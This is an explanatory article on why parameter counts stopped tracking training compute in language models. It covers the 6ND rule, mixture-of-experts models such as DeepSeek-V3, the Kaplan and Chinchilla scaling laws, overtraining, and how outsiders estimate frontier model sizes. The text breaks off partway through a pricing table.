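# Parameter count and training compute in claims about AI scaling

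## What do parameter count, training compute and inference compute measure?

People often argue that AI scaling has stopped because the leading language models stopped getting bigger. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Scaling means improving these models by training them with more text and computation, and by making them larger. For several years, training text, computation and model size all grew together. OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and two years later its GPT-3 had 175 billion. Then model size stopped growing. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, an article for the research institute Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) estimated that the best models of late 2024 were roughly a tenth the size of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

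Erdil pointed out that a developer can increase training compute without changing the model's size, and he did not conclude that scaling had stopped. Training compute can increase while parameter count stays the same because the two measure different things.

### Parameters, tokens and operations

A language model consists mostly of large tables of numbers, called matrices. To process a text, the model splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes that list through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies it by several matrices. The numbers in these matrices are the model's parameters. They start random, and training adjusts them until the model predicts well. A model's size usually means its parameter count, which determines how much memory the model takes up but doesn't indicate how long the developer trained it.

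Tokens are somewhat smaller than words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a collection of web pages containing 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word. The ratio differs between developers. Meta's Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, while DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 128,000, and a larger vocabulary generally splits the same text into fewer tokens. A trillion tokens is therefore not quite the same amount of text at every company, but the difference is small compared with the sevenfold and tenfold gaps that matter here.

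The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to the institute's database of models, counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two FLOP, as chip makers usually do. Some papers count the pair as one operation, so their figures must be doubled before they are compared with figures that count it as two. Older OpenAI papers use the petaflop/s-day, which equals 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

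Training has two main stages, pretraining and post-training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta's Llama Team, 2024) describes pretraining as training a model at massive scale on a simple task such as predicting the next word. In post-training, which covers everything after that, the developer tunes the model to follow instructions and strengthens particular skills such as coding. This sometimes involves reinforcement learning, in which a person or a program scores the model's outputs and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Training compute is the number of FLOP in the final training run. It excludes earlier experiments and abandoned attempts, which count towards the developer's R&D compute.

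Developers rarely publish how much compute each stage of training uses, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) gives a breakdown in GPU-hours, the hours of work done by the chips that train and run these models. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours, extending the length of text that the model can handle at once took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000, less than 0.2 percent of the total. DeepSeek stated that these figures exclude earlier research and experiments. A count of pretraining operations covers nearly all the training compute for a model like this one, but it would not for a model with a long reinforcement-learning stage.

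### The rule C ≈ 6ND

Let N be the number of parameters used to process each token, D the number of training tokens, and C the training compute. A short calculation relates the three quantities.

Each matrix W in a layer turns an incoming list of numbers x into an outgoing list y = Wx. Each parameter in W multiplies one number from x, and the program adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, so passing one token through a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations. This forward pass ends with a prediction of the next token.

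During training a backward pass follows. The program compares the prediction with the token that actually came next and then works from the last layer to the first, finding out how a small change in each parameter would have changed the error. Every matrix requires two calculations here:

- how the error depends on the entries of W, which the program needs in order to adjust them;
- how the error depends on x, which is the output of the layer before, so that the program can repeat the procedure one layer down.

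Each calculation involves about as many operations as the forward pass did. The backward pass therefore costs about 4N, forward and backward together cost 6N per token, and over the whole of training

C ≈ 6ND.

Kaplan and colleagues set out this estimate in 2020. Later that year, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3 and applied the estimate to it. Multiplying 6 × 174.6 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens gives 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. D counts tokens processed, so a developer who trains twice on the same text counts it twice.

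The main thing that the rule leaves out is part of the attention operation, in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. Some of that work involves no parameters at all and grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues put the full forward cost per token at about

2N + 2 · n_layer · n_ctx · d_model,

where n_layer is the number of layers, n_ctx the number of tokens in the text and d_model the length of the list that represents each token. In a model of standard proportions N is about 12 · n_layer · d_model², so the second term is n_ctx / (12 · d_model) times the first. Suppose d_model is 8,192. With 2,048 tokens of text, the omitted term adds 2 percent. With 131,072 tokens it is a third larger than the term that the rule keeps. Developers do most of their pretraining on short stretches of text (about 8,000 tokens for the largest Llama 3 model, about 4,000 for DeepSeek-V3),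 and Brown and colleagues put the omission at under 10 percent for the models they analysed. As an estimate of pretraining compute the rule is good enough. It is much less safe for a model that works through very long documents.

### Inference compute

Inference means running a trained model. It requires only the forward pass, so it takes about 2N FLOP for each token in both the prompt and the answer. A dense model with 70 billion parameters uses about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, or 1.4 × 10¹⁴ for a thousand tokens. If the same model also writes ten thousand tokens of intermediate reasoning before it answers, its inference compute rises more than tenfold, while its parameter count stays the same.

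Inference compute, unlike training compute, is not a fixed property of a model. It depends on how long the answers are and, over the model's service life, on how many people use it. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6ND operations, and running it on T tokens takes 2NT, so the two are equal when T = 3D. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens has to process 45 trillion in service before running it has taken as many operations as training it.

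The number of operations also only partly determines how long inference takes and how much it costs. When a model generates an answer one token at a time, the chips must repeatedly fetch parameters from memory. DeepSeek-AI reports that for most of its model's parameters, this fetching, rather than the arithmetic, is the bottleneck during generation.

### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

N includes only the parameters that work on each token. In a dense model, such as GPT-3 or any of the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, every parameter works on every token, so N is the parameter count.

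Other designs use only some of their parameters for each token, so parameter count alone does not determine computation. In Google's T5, the parameters fall into two halves and each token passes through only one, so Brown and colleagues counted three FLOP per parameter per token instead of six. They also described a line of research that used mixture of experts to raise the parameter count without raising computation, so that a model could store more information. By 2024, DeepSeek was using this method at very large scale.

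In most of its layers, a mixture-of-experts model has many small blocks of parameters, called experts, instead of the one large block that a dense model has. A router in each of these layers selects which experts process a given token. The model's total parameters are all those it stores, and its active parameters are those used to process any one token.

DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, and each layer after the third has its own router, 256 routed experts and one shared expert that every token uses. For each routed expert, the router holds a reference vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts like any other parameters. When a token reaches the layer, the router computes how closely the token's current list of numbers matches each of the 256 vectors and turns each match into a score between 0 and 1. It sends the token to the eight routed experts with the highest scores. The layer then adds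 up their outputs, giving more weight to those from experts with higher scores, and adds the output of the shared expert.

Without correction, a router of this kind can send most tokens to a few experts. DeepSeek's engineers dealt with this by adding an adjustment to each expert's score when the router chose the top eight. After every training step, they lowered the adjustment for experts that had received too many tokens and raised it for those that had received too few.

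These settings almost entirely determine DeepSeek-V3's two parameter counts, 671 billion total and 37 billion active. Each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 entries, or about 44 million parameters. The 257 experts in each of the 58 layers add up to about 656 billion parameters, nearly the whole model. Each token goes through nine experts per layer, which hold about 23 billion parameters across all 58 layers. About 14 billion more parameters lie outside the experts and process practically every token, which brings the active count to 37 billion.

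The other 634 billion parameters still have to be in memory, because the router may send the next token to any expert, and a service with many simultaneous users is using most of the experts at any moment. At one byte per parameter, the model fills 671 gigabytes, more than eight 80-gigabyte chips can hold, whereas a dense model of 37 billion parameters would fit on one. The smallest unit on which DeepSeek processes prompts has 32 GPUs, each holding eight of a layer's 256 experts plus a spare copy of a busy one. The smallest unit for writing answers has 320 GPUs. Total parameter count therefore affects how much hardware someone has to buy to run the model. But an expert that the router doesn't select performs no arithmetic on the token, so a formula that counts arithmetic has to leave it out. Epoch AI accordingly tells its estimators to count only the active experts.

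### Five models worked through

The table applies both rules to five models, using inputs from the developers' own documents: Brown and colleagues' paper for GPT-3; *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) for Llama 2 70B; Meta's model card for Llama 3 70B; *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* for Llama 3.1 405B; and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* for DeepSeek-V3.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Training compute, 6ND (FLOP) | Inference per token, 2N (FLOP) |
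| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 174.6 billion | 174.6 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10¹¹ |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 8.1 × 10¹¹ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.4 × 10¹⁰ |

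The table uses the 2 trillion training tokens reported in Llama 2's own paper, but the Llama Team later gave the figure as 1.8 trillion. The model card for Llama 3 70B lists "15T+" tokens, so 15 trillion is a minimum.

For GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 405B the developers published a compute figure as well, and the table reproduces both. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, since Brown and colleagues obtained their figure from the same formula and Meta may have done so too. Chip time offers a more independent check. Training Llama 2 70B took 1.72 million hours on Nvidia's A100 chips. If the run needed 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, each chip averaged about 136 trillion FLOP/s. Llama 3 70B took 6.4 million hours on the newer H100, which works out at about 273 trillion FLOP/s. Meta's launch post for Llama 3 reports a best rate of over 400 trillion per chip, so an average of 273 trillion is believable. (Forecasters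 run this calculation in the other direction, from chips to compute, when a developer discloses nothing else.)

The same check catches an easy mistake with DeepSeek-V3, which is to put its total parameters into the formula instead of its active ones. That gives 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 18 times too much. To perform that many operations in 2.664 million GPU-hours, each chip would have had to sustain some 6,200 trillion FLOP/s, about fifteen times Meta's best rate on chips of the same generation. DeepSeek did use a faster, less precise number format for much of the arithmetic, but that can't account for a fifteenfold difference. With active parameters, the rate is an ordinary 343 trillion FLOP/s. The mistake also makes DeepSeek-V3's training run look more than 50% larger than Llama 3.1 405B's, when it used less than a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI's *Top 10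 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* likewise puts DeepSeek-V3's compute at about a tenth of Llama 3's.

Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. With D fixed and every parameter active, C is proportional to N, so either number can be used to compare models within that family. This makes it easy to see why people came to treat size as a stand-in for compute, but it was already a poor one across families. A table in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists three models from Google and DeepMind with almost identical training compute, between 5.4 and 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP: Gopher with 280 billion parameters, LaMDA with 137 billion and Chinchilla with 70 billion. In an older example from the GPT-3 paper, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large both have 355 million parameters, but RoBERTa-Large took eight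 times the compute because its developers trained it on eight times as many tokens.

The table's 2023 and 2024 models all took more training compute than any of these older ones. Among them, too, a model with more parameters did not always take more compute to train. DeepSeek-V3 has nearly ten times as many parameters as Llama 3 70B, but its training took about half as many operations.

Parameter count alone does not show the improvement from Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B. The two models are the same size, but the newer one used about 7.5 times the training compute and was clearly better. The pretrained model's score rose from 69.7 to 79.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and from 65.7 to 81.3 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Compute does not explain all of this improvement, since the Llama Team attributes its gains to better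 and more varied data as well as to larger training runs.

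## Why did parameter count stop tracking training compute?

Meta used all of Llama 3 70B's extra training compute to train on more tokens. It could have built a larger model instead, because a given amount of compute fixes only the product of model size and data (C ≈ 6ND). Researchers have to find the best split between the two by experiment. In 2020, developers followed an estimate that put most new compute into parameters, so size and compute rose together. Later estimates put much less of it into parameters.

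### The case for very large models

Researchers judge a split by the model's loss. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next, averaged over a long text. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2 nats means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14 percent.

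Kaplan and colleagues trained many small models and found that loss fell smoothly as size, data or compute grew. If neither data nor training time held a model back, doubling its parameters multiplied its loss by about 0.95. They then looked for the model size that gave the lowest loss at each level of compute, and found

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27.

With ten times the compute, a developer following this rule would make the model 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens. With a hundred times the compute, the factors are 29 and 3.5.

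The rule favoured size because larger models reached any given loss after seeing less text than smaller models needed. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." A small model gains little from the last operations before it stops improving, and they found that the same operations reduced loss more in a larger model whose training stopped well before that point.

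Developers acted on this by building larger models without adding much training data. GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), Jurassic-1 from AI21 Labs (178 billion) and DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion) were each trained on about 300 billion tokens, and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) was trained on 270 billion. These models had between half a token and two tokens per parameter. Because the number of training tokens was nearly constant, size tracked compute across these models much as it did within the GPT-3 family. Megatron-Turing NLG had 3.0 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and used about 2.7 times the compute.

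Kaplan and colleagues based the rule on much smaller models, the largest of which had 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's. They also noticed that their equations would eventually contradict each other. If data grew as slowly as the rule recommended, the loss predicted from compute would fall below the lowest loss they predicted was possible with that much data. They estimated that this would happen at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, or 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, but warned that the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. GPT-3 used 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, so developers were already close to the point where the rule might fail.

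### Chinchilla

In 2022 a team at DeepMind reported that it had failed. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways:

- They trained models of fixed sizes for several different lengths of time and noted which model had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
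- They fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and varied model size within each. Loss fell and then rose again as size increased, and the bottom of the curve marked the best size.
- They fitted a formula for loss to the results of all these runs.

The exponents for parameter count (N) were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, and those for training tokens (D) were 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54. Training data should therefore about double each time model size doubles. The best models had around 20 training tokens per parameter, at least ten times as many as GPT-3 or Gopher.

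To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion). Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, against Gopher's 60.0, and did better on 51 of the exam's 57 subjects. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks, it averaged 65.1 percent against Gopher's 54.4. It also beat the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on most of the tests they had in common.

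The comparison was imperfect. Chinchilla used a newer optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), which by itself improves results somewhat. It was also trained on over four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include some test passages. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore put less weight on its large advantage at predicting text and more on its results on MMLU and BIG-bench, where they were less concerned about this overlap. They also had only these two large runs to compare. Still, Chinchilla beat Gopher by a wide margin with a quarter of the parameters, so ranking the two models by parameter count would have put them in the wrong order.

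### The loss formula

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss a perfect model would still have, because no one can predict text with certainty. A/N^α is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on a limited number of tokens. Adding parameters shrinks only the first penalty, and adding tokens shrinks only the second.

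The best split follows from a small trade. Suppose a developer makes the model 1 percent larger and trains it on 1 percent fewer tokens, which leaves 6ND almost unchanged. The size penalty falls by α percent of its value and the data penalty rises by β percent of its value. If the fall is bigger than the rise, the trade is worth making, and the developer should go on until the two are equal:

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β.

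Combining this with C = 6ND gives N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are about equal, both exponents are about one half.

The published coefficients contained a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the colours in one of DeepMind's charts and fitted the formula again. They noticed that the original coefficients implied about 70 tokens per parameter, even though the other two methods, and Chinchilla itself, pointed to 20. The original uncertainty range was also so narrow that it would have taken some 600,000 training runs to justify it. The DeepMind team confirmed the cause. Their fitting program had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, and this made it stop before it had found the best fit. Rounding the coefficients for publication made things worse. The corrected formula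 is

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658,

and it gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other methods. So the correction changed the formula but left the main finding in place.

By these numbers, Gopher had too many parameters for the 300 billion tokens it was trained on. Its size penalty was 0.050 and its data penalty was 0.132. Chinchilla's penalties were closer to balance, at 0.081 and 0.075. The predicted loss is 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla. Because no model can get below 1.817, this small difference is about a seventh of the most that Gopher's loss could be reduced.

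Twenty tokens per parameter is a rule of thumb. Besiroglu and colleagues mention that Bi and colleagues (2024) also found that model size and data should grow roughly together, but that the best ratio was lower for higher-quality training text.

The switch to Chinchilla's rule had two effects on parameter counts. First, the best model for a given compute budget became several times smaller. Erdil lists this among the causes of the shrinking he observed and describes it as a one-time effect. Second, parameter count now permanently grows more slowly than compute. If it grows as the square root of compute, a hundredfold increase in compute produces only a tenfold increase in size. When a developer follows the rule exactly, the parameter counts of its models will understate the growth in compute by more with each release.

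*Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimated that a trillion-parameter model would have cost about $25 million to train on the older trend, but would cost about $650 million on Chinchilla's trend and be much more capable. Lohn concluded that training compute was a better measure than parameter count for comparing models.

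### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed Kaplan and colleagues' error to the learning rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far training moves the parameters at each step, and it normally rises during a short warmup and then gradually decays. Kaplan and colleagues used one long decay schedule for every run, so a run measured partway through had not yet benefited from the decay. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this made short training look less effective than it was. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives a similar account, tracing the error to extrapolation from the early part of training.

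Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by recreating the older experiment and changing one thing at a time. Their analysis covered more than 900 training runs. The table shows the exponent for N after each change, on a web text dataset called RefinedWeb.

| Set-up (each row keeps the earlier changes unless noted) | Exponent for N |
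| --- | --- |
| Recreation of the 2020 experiment | 0.835 |
| Counting the operations in the model's last layer | 0.706 |
| Shortening the warmup for smaller models | 0.602 |
| Matching the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.571 |
| Tuning batch size, learning rate and one optimizer setting for each model size, with no decay | 0.497 |

(The starting value is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues reached 0.73 only after a correction for batch size, the number of tokens processed per step. Their uncorrected exponent was 0.88.)

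The last layer turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates compute by roughly 10 percent in the larger models that Porian and colleagues trained and by roughly 90 percent in the smaller ones, which changes the slope of the trend. The warmup was a problem because it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens regardless of model size. Small models had to finish it before they could learn at full speed, so they appeared to need more text than they did. As a result, larger compute budgets seemed to require hardly any additional text, and the extra compute seemed to belong in parameters instead.

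Porian and colleagues found that learning-rate decay, the explanation Hoffmann and colleagues had offered, made little difference, and they matched the Chinchilla exponent without it. So the preference for very large models came mostly from how the 2020 team had counted operations and tuned its smallest models. Fixing these faults closes the gap between the two results, which is good evidence for the newer rule. However, the models tested were small, with at most 901 million parameters.

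### Training past the optimum

Chinchilla's rule minimises loss for a fixed amount of training compute and ignores what happens after training. A company with many users cares about that too, because every token it serves takes about 2N FLOP. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, asked how a developer should choose N and D in order to reach a given loss at the lowest total cost in compute. If T is the number of tokens that the model will process in service, the problem is to minimise

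6ND + 2NT, subject to L(N, D) = ℓ,

where ℓ is the target loss. When T is zero the answer is Chinchilla's. As T grows, a smaller model becomes more attractive, because it saves operations on every token served, and the developer makes up for the lost parameters with more training text. The equations have no neat algebraic solution, so Sardana and colleagues solved them numerically.

Under the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss is 1.974, and its split between parameters and training tokens is close to the best one for its compute. Suppose a developer wants a model with the same loss and expects it to process 10 trillion tokens in service. A 35-billion-parameter model has a size penalty of 0.104, compared with Chinchilla's 0.081. To reach the same loss, its data penalty has to be 0.053 instead of Chinchilla's 0.075. Solving 2085.43/D^0.3658 = 0.053 gives about 3.6 trillion training tokens.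 The table includes the same calculation for a 20-billion-parameter model.

| Parameters | Tokens needed for the same loss | Tokens per parameter | Training, 6ND (FLOP) | Service, 2NT (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 14.0 × 10²³ | 19.9 × 10²³ |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 7.7 × 10²³ | 7.0 × 10²³ | 14.7 × 10²³ |
| 20 billion | 16.2 trillion | 811 | 19.5 × 10²³ | 4.0 × 10²³ | 23.5 × 10²³ |

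The 35-billion-parameter model takes 30 percent more compute to train than Chinchilla but 26 percent less over its lifetime. Its savings in service offset the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens, and it is almost exactly the best size for serving 10 trillion. A 20-billion-parameter model is too small, because the extra training takes more compute than the smaller size saves in service. In the formula, a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters can't match Chinchilla however long it trains, because its size penalty alone exceeds Chinchilla's size and data penalties combined.

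Overtraining means deliberately training a model on more tokens than is compute-optimal. Developers use more compute in training so that running the model takes less. Someone looking only at parameter counts would see a model half the size and might conclude that the developer had cut back on compute.

Sardana and colleagues give a similar example. A developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens would save 28 percent of total compute by training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times the data. They used the original Chinchilla coefficients. With the corrected ones, the best model for the same demand has around 12 billion parameters, and the saving is over 40 percent.

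These calculations depend on the formula holding at high ratios of tokens to parameters, where Hoffmann and colleagues had little data. Sardana and colleagues therefore trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. The smallest was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the larger ones, tested at ratios no higher than 1,000, showed no sign of levelling off. But a formula fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter exaggerated how much additional text would help. The 35-billion-parameter model in the table would therefore probably need somewhat more than 3.6 trillion tokens, and the figure for the 20-billion-parameter model is much less reliable.

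Another simplification works in the opposite direction. Counting operations treats a FLOP used to run a model as equal to a FLOP used to train it, but the former is usually more expensive. Chips typically achieve 40 to 60 percent of their peak speed in training, but can drop to about 1 percent when a model writes text one token at a time. For a demand of 2 trillion tokens, Sardana and colleagues calculated that a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model uses only 1.3 percent more FLOP than the model of the same quality that uses the fewest, but costs 36 percent more than the cheapest one. A company that minimises its bill will therefore choose a smaller model than a company that minimises operations. It has to guess the demand in advance, because it must fix the model's size before training begins.

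Meta's Llama 2 70B had about 29 training tokens per parameter, not far above Chinchilla's ratio, but Llama 3 70B had about 214 and Llama 3 8B about 1,900. Under the corrected formula, the 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Meta used to train Llama 3 70B would have given the lowest loss in a model of roughly 250 billion parameters trained on 4.3 trillion tokens. This estimate is rough because the formula describes much smaller runs on DeepMind's training text. Still, it suggests that Meta chose a model less than a third of that size so that it would be cheaper to run.

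Erdil dates the wider change to the period after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, when demand far exceeded what companies had probably planned for. Until then, they had mostly tried to minimise training compute for a given level of ability. He adds that there is even more reason to keep models small if they write long reasoning before answering, because they generate many more tokens per question.

### Distillation and synthetic data

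The 6ND formula accounts for the extra compute used in overtraining. But developers can also use compute to produce better training material, and neither the formula nor the parameter count reflects that compute.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate an existing larger one. The simplest way is to have the large model write text and then train the small model on it. If the developer has access to the large model's internals, the small model can also learn from the probabilities that the large one gave to every candidate token, which contain more information than the single token that came next. Erdil thought it likely that OpenAI and Anthropic had distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models, though neither company had published enough to establish whether they had.

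Researchers disagreed early on about how well distillation works. Lohn describes the case of Alpaca, which Stanford researchers made in 2023 by training Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on a few hundred dollars' worth of ChatGPT's output. They reported that human judges found Alpaca comparable to ChatGPT. Other researchers then showed that it had picked up ChatGPT's style more than its knowledge, and later work with better methods narrowed the gap again. Lohn expected distillation to work to some degree but to have limits.

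Synthetic data is text that a model generates for training, and it need not come from a larger model. Erdil compares it to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which played games against itself and learned from them. For instance, a developer can have a model attempt a problem many times and keep only the best solutions. The number of training tokens may stay the same, but each one takes much more compute to produce. Erdil points out that this lets a developer increase compute without changing the model's size or Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters.

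Generating training data can take more compute than training on it. A dense model with 400 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10²³ FLOP to generate a trillion tokens, while training a 35-billion-parameter model on them takes 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about a quarter as much. If the developer keeps only one token in ten, generating the tokens takes nearly forty times as much compute as training on the ones kept. Erdil counts the compute used to generate data as training compute, but an estimate based on 6ND leaves it out. Two estimates for the same model could therefore differ several times over even if both are calculated correctly.

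### Scaling laws for sparse models

All the changes described so far make a model smaller than you would expect from its training compute. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of their parameters on each token, can make it larger. Google's Switch Transformer (2021) was an early model to pass a trillion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues give its size as 1.7 trillion and note that it needed relatively few FLOP to train and run. They estimate that a compute-optimal dense model with a trillion parameters would take 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about 220 times as much as Gopher.

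*Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a study done at Apple, examines why a developer would want parameters that mostly go unused. The researchers held training compute fixed and varied the model's size and its sparsity, which they define as the fraction of experts that a token does not use (87.5 percent corresponds to 8x sparsity). They repeated this at several compute budgets, including 10²⁰ FLOP, and fitted a surface to the resulting losses.

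At every compute budget, sparser models reached a lower loss. As sparsity increased, the best total parameter count rose and the best active count fell. Abnar and colleagues attribute the lower loss to both changes. More total parameters give the model more capacity to fit the data, and fewer active parameters reduce the compute per token, so the same budget covers more tokens.

For a fixed amount of training compute C, a fall in the best active parameter count N raises the best ratio of training tokens D to active parameters. Since D = C/(6N), the ratio D/N equals C/(6N²). If N falls by 30 percent, the model trains on 43 percent more tokens and the ratio roughly doubles.

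The advantage of sparse models depends on being able to add total parameters. When Abnar and colleagues fixed the total, raising sparsity meant reducing active parameters, and beyond some point this made the model worse. The best level of sparsity rose with model size and fell with compute budget. A developer with limited memory but plenty of compute would therefore do better with a denser model.

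Lower loss also did not always mean better results on other tasks. Sparse and dense models with the same loss did about equally well on tests of language understanding, common sense and world knowledge, but the sparser models did worse on reading comprehension. Abnar and colleagues suspect that this is because reading comprehension benefits from more computation per token, and sparse models do less of it, but they say that this needs further study. They also found that writing out their reasoning, which adds computation, helped sparse models more than dense ones of similar active size.

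Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), at Amazon, extended this in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, fitting a new law to models with 104 million to 2.7 billion active parameters and up to 79 billion in total. At a budget of 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, predicted loss kept falling up to the sparsest setting in their data, where 98.5 percent of parameters were idle (about 67x sparsity). They therefore found no best level of sparsity within that range when counting only operations.

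Real hardware limits how sparse a model can usefully be. Very sparse models lose time moving tokens between the chips that hold different experts, so the chips perform fewer useful operations per hour. Sarkar and colleagues gave each design the same four servers for five days and let it train on as many tokens as it could process in that time. When more than 96 percent of a model was idle (25x sparsity), the servers could no longer deliver the operations that the fixed budget assumed. The best design under the time limit had a predicted loss 0.031 lower than that of the sparsest design. That difference is slightly larger than the 0.026 gap that the corrected formula gives between Gopher and Chinchilla, though the two figures come from different training text.

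Earlier work was less favourable to sparse models. In a study by Clark and colleagues (2022), the benefit of adding experts shrank as models grew. But that study trained every model on the same number of tokens, and Hoffmann and colleagues suggested that it might therefore have underestimated the benefit. The later results fit that suggestion, since much of the benefit of sparsity comes from being able to train on more text. However, none of these experiments came near the scale of the largest models, and the 10²⁰ FLOP budget at Apple was less than a five-thousandth of Chinchilla's.

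Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter comes from dense models, so it is a poor test of whether a sparse model has had too much or too little training. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which is 22 for each of its total parameters and 400 for each active one. By that ratio, it looks nearly compute-optimal if you count all its parameters and trained on 20 times too many tokens if you count only the active ones, but neither conclusion is reliable.

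## Did frontier models stop growing, and how can outsiders tell?

OpenAI published the parameter counts of GPT-1 and GPT-3 but has never published GPT-4's, and by 2024 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disclosed the size of its best model. Anyone who says that frontier models shrank after GPT-4 is therefore relying partly on leaks and estimates. (Frontier models are usually those that took the most compute to train at the time of their release, though Erdil uses the term for the most capable ones.)

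| Model | Year | Total parameters | Status of the figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 117 million | Disclosed |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | Disclosed |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 1.8 trillion | Leaked, never confirmed |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | Disclosed |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | about 200 billion | Estimated by Erdil |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | about 400 billion | Estimated by Erdil |

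GPT-3 had about 1,500 times as many parameters as GPT-1, and GPT-4 reportedly had ten times as many as GPT-3. Erdil calculated that the leading models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024 if sizes had kept growing as they did after GPT-3. He estimated that the largest had around 400 billion.

The leaked figure for GPT-4 affects more than one row of the table, because Erdil estimated the size of GPT-4o as a fraction of GPT-4's. If the leak was wrong, his estimate is wrong in roughly the same proportion.

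### Estimating size from speed and price

Erdil began with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and count. In late 2024 the two best were Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, according to an index that the company Artificial Analysis computes from many benchmarks. Both did better overall than the original GPT-4. A developer could therefore match GPT-4 with less than a tenth of its reported parameters, but this doesn't prove that OpenAI had done so.

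He then compared how fast OpenAI and Anthropic served their models and how much they charged.

| Model | Output tokens per second, per user | Price per million output tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | not given | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | up to about 55 | $30 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 100 to 150 | $10 |
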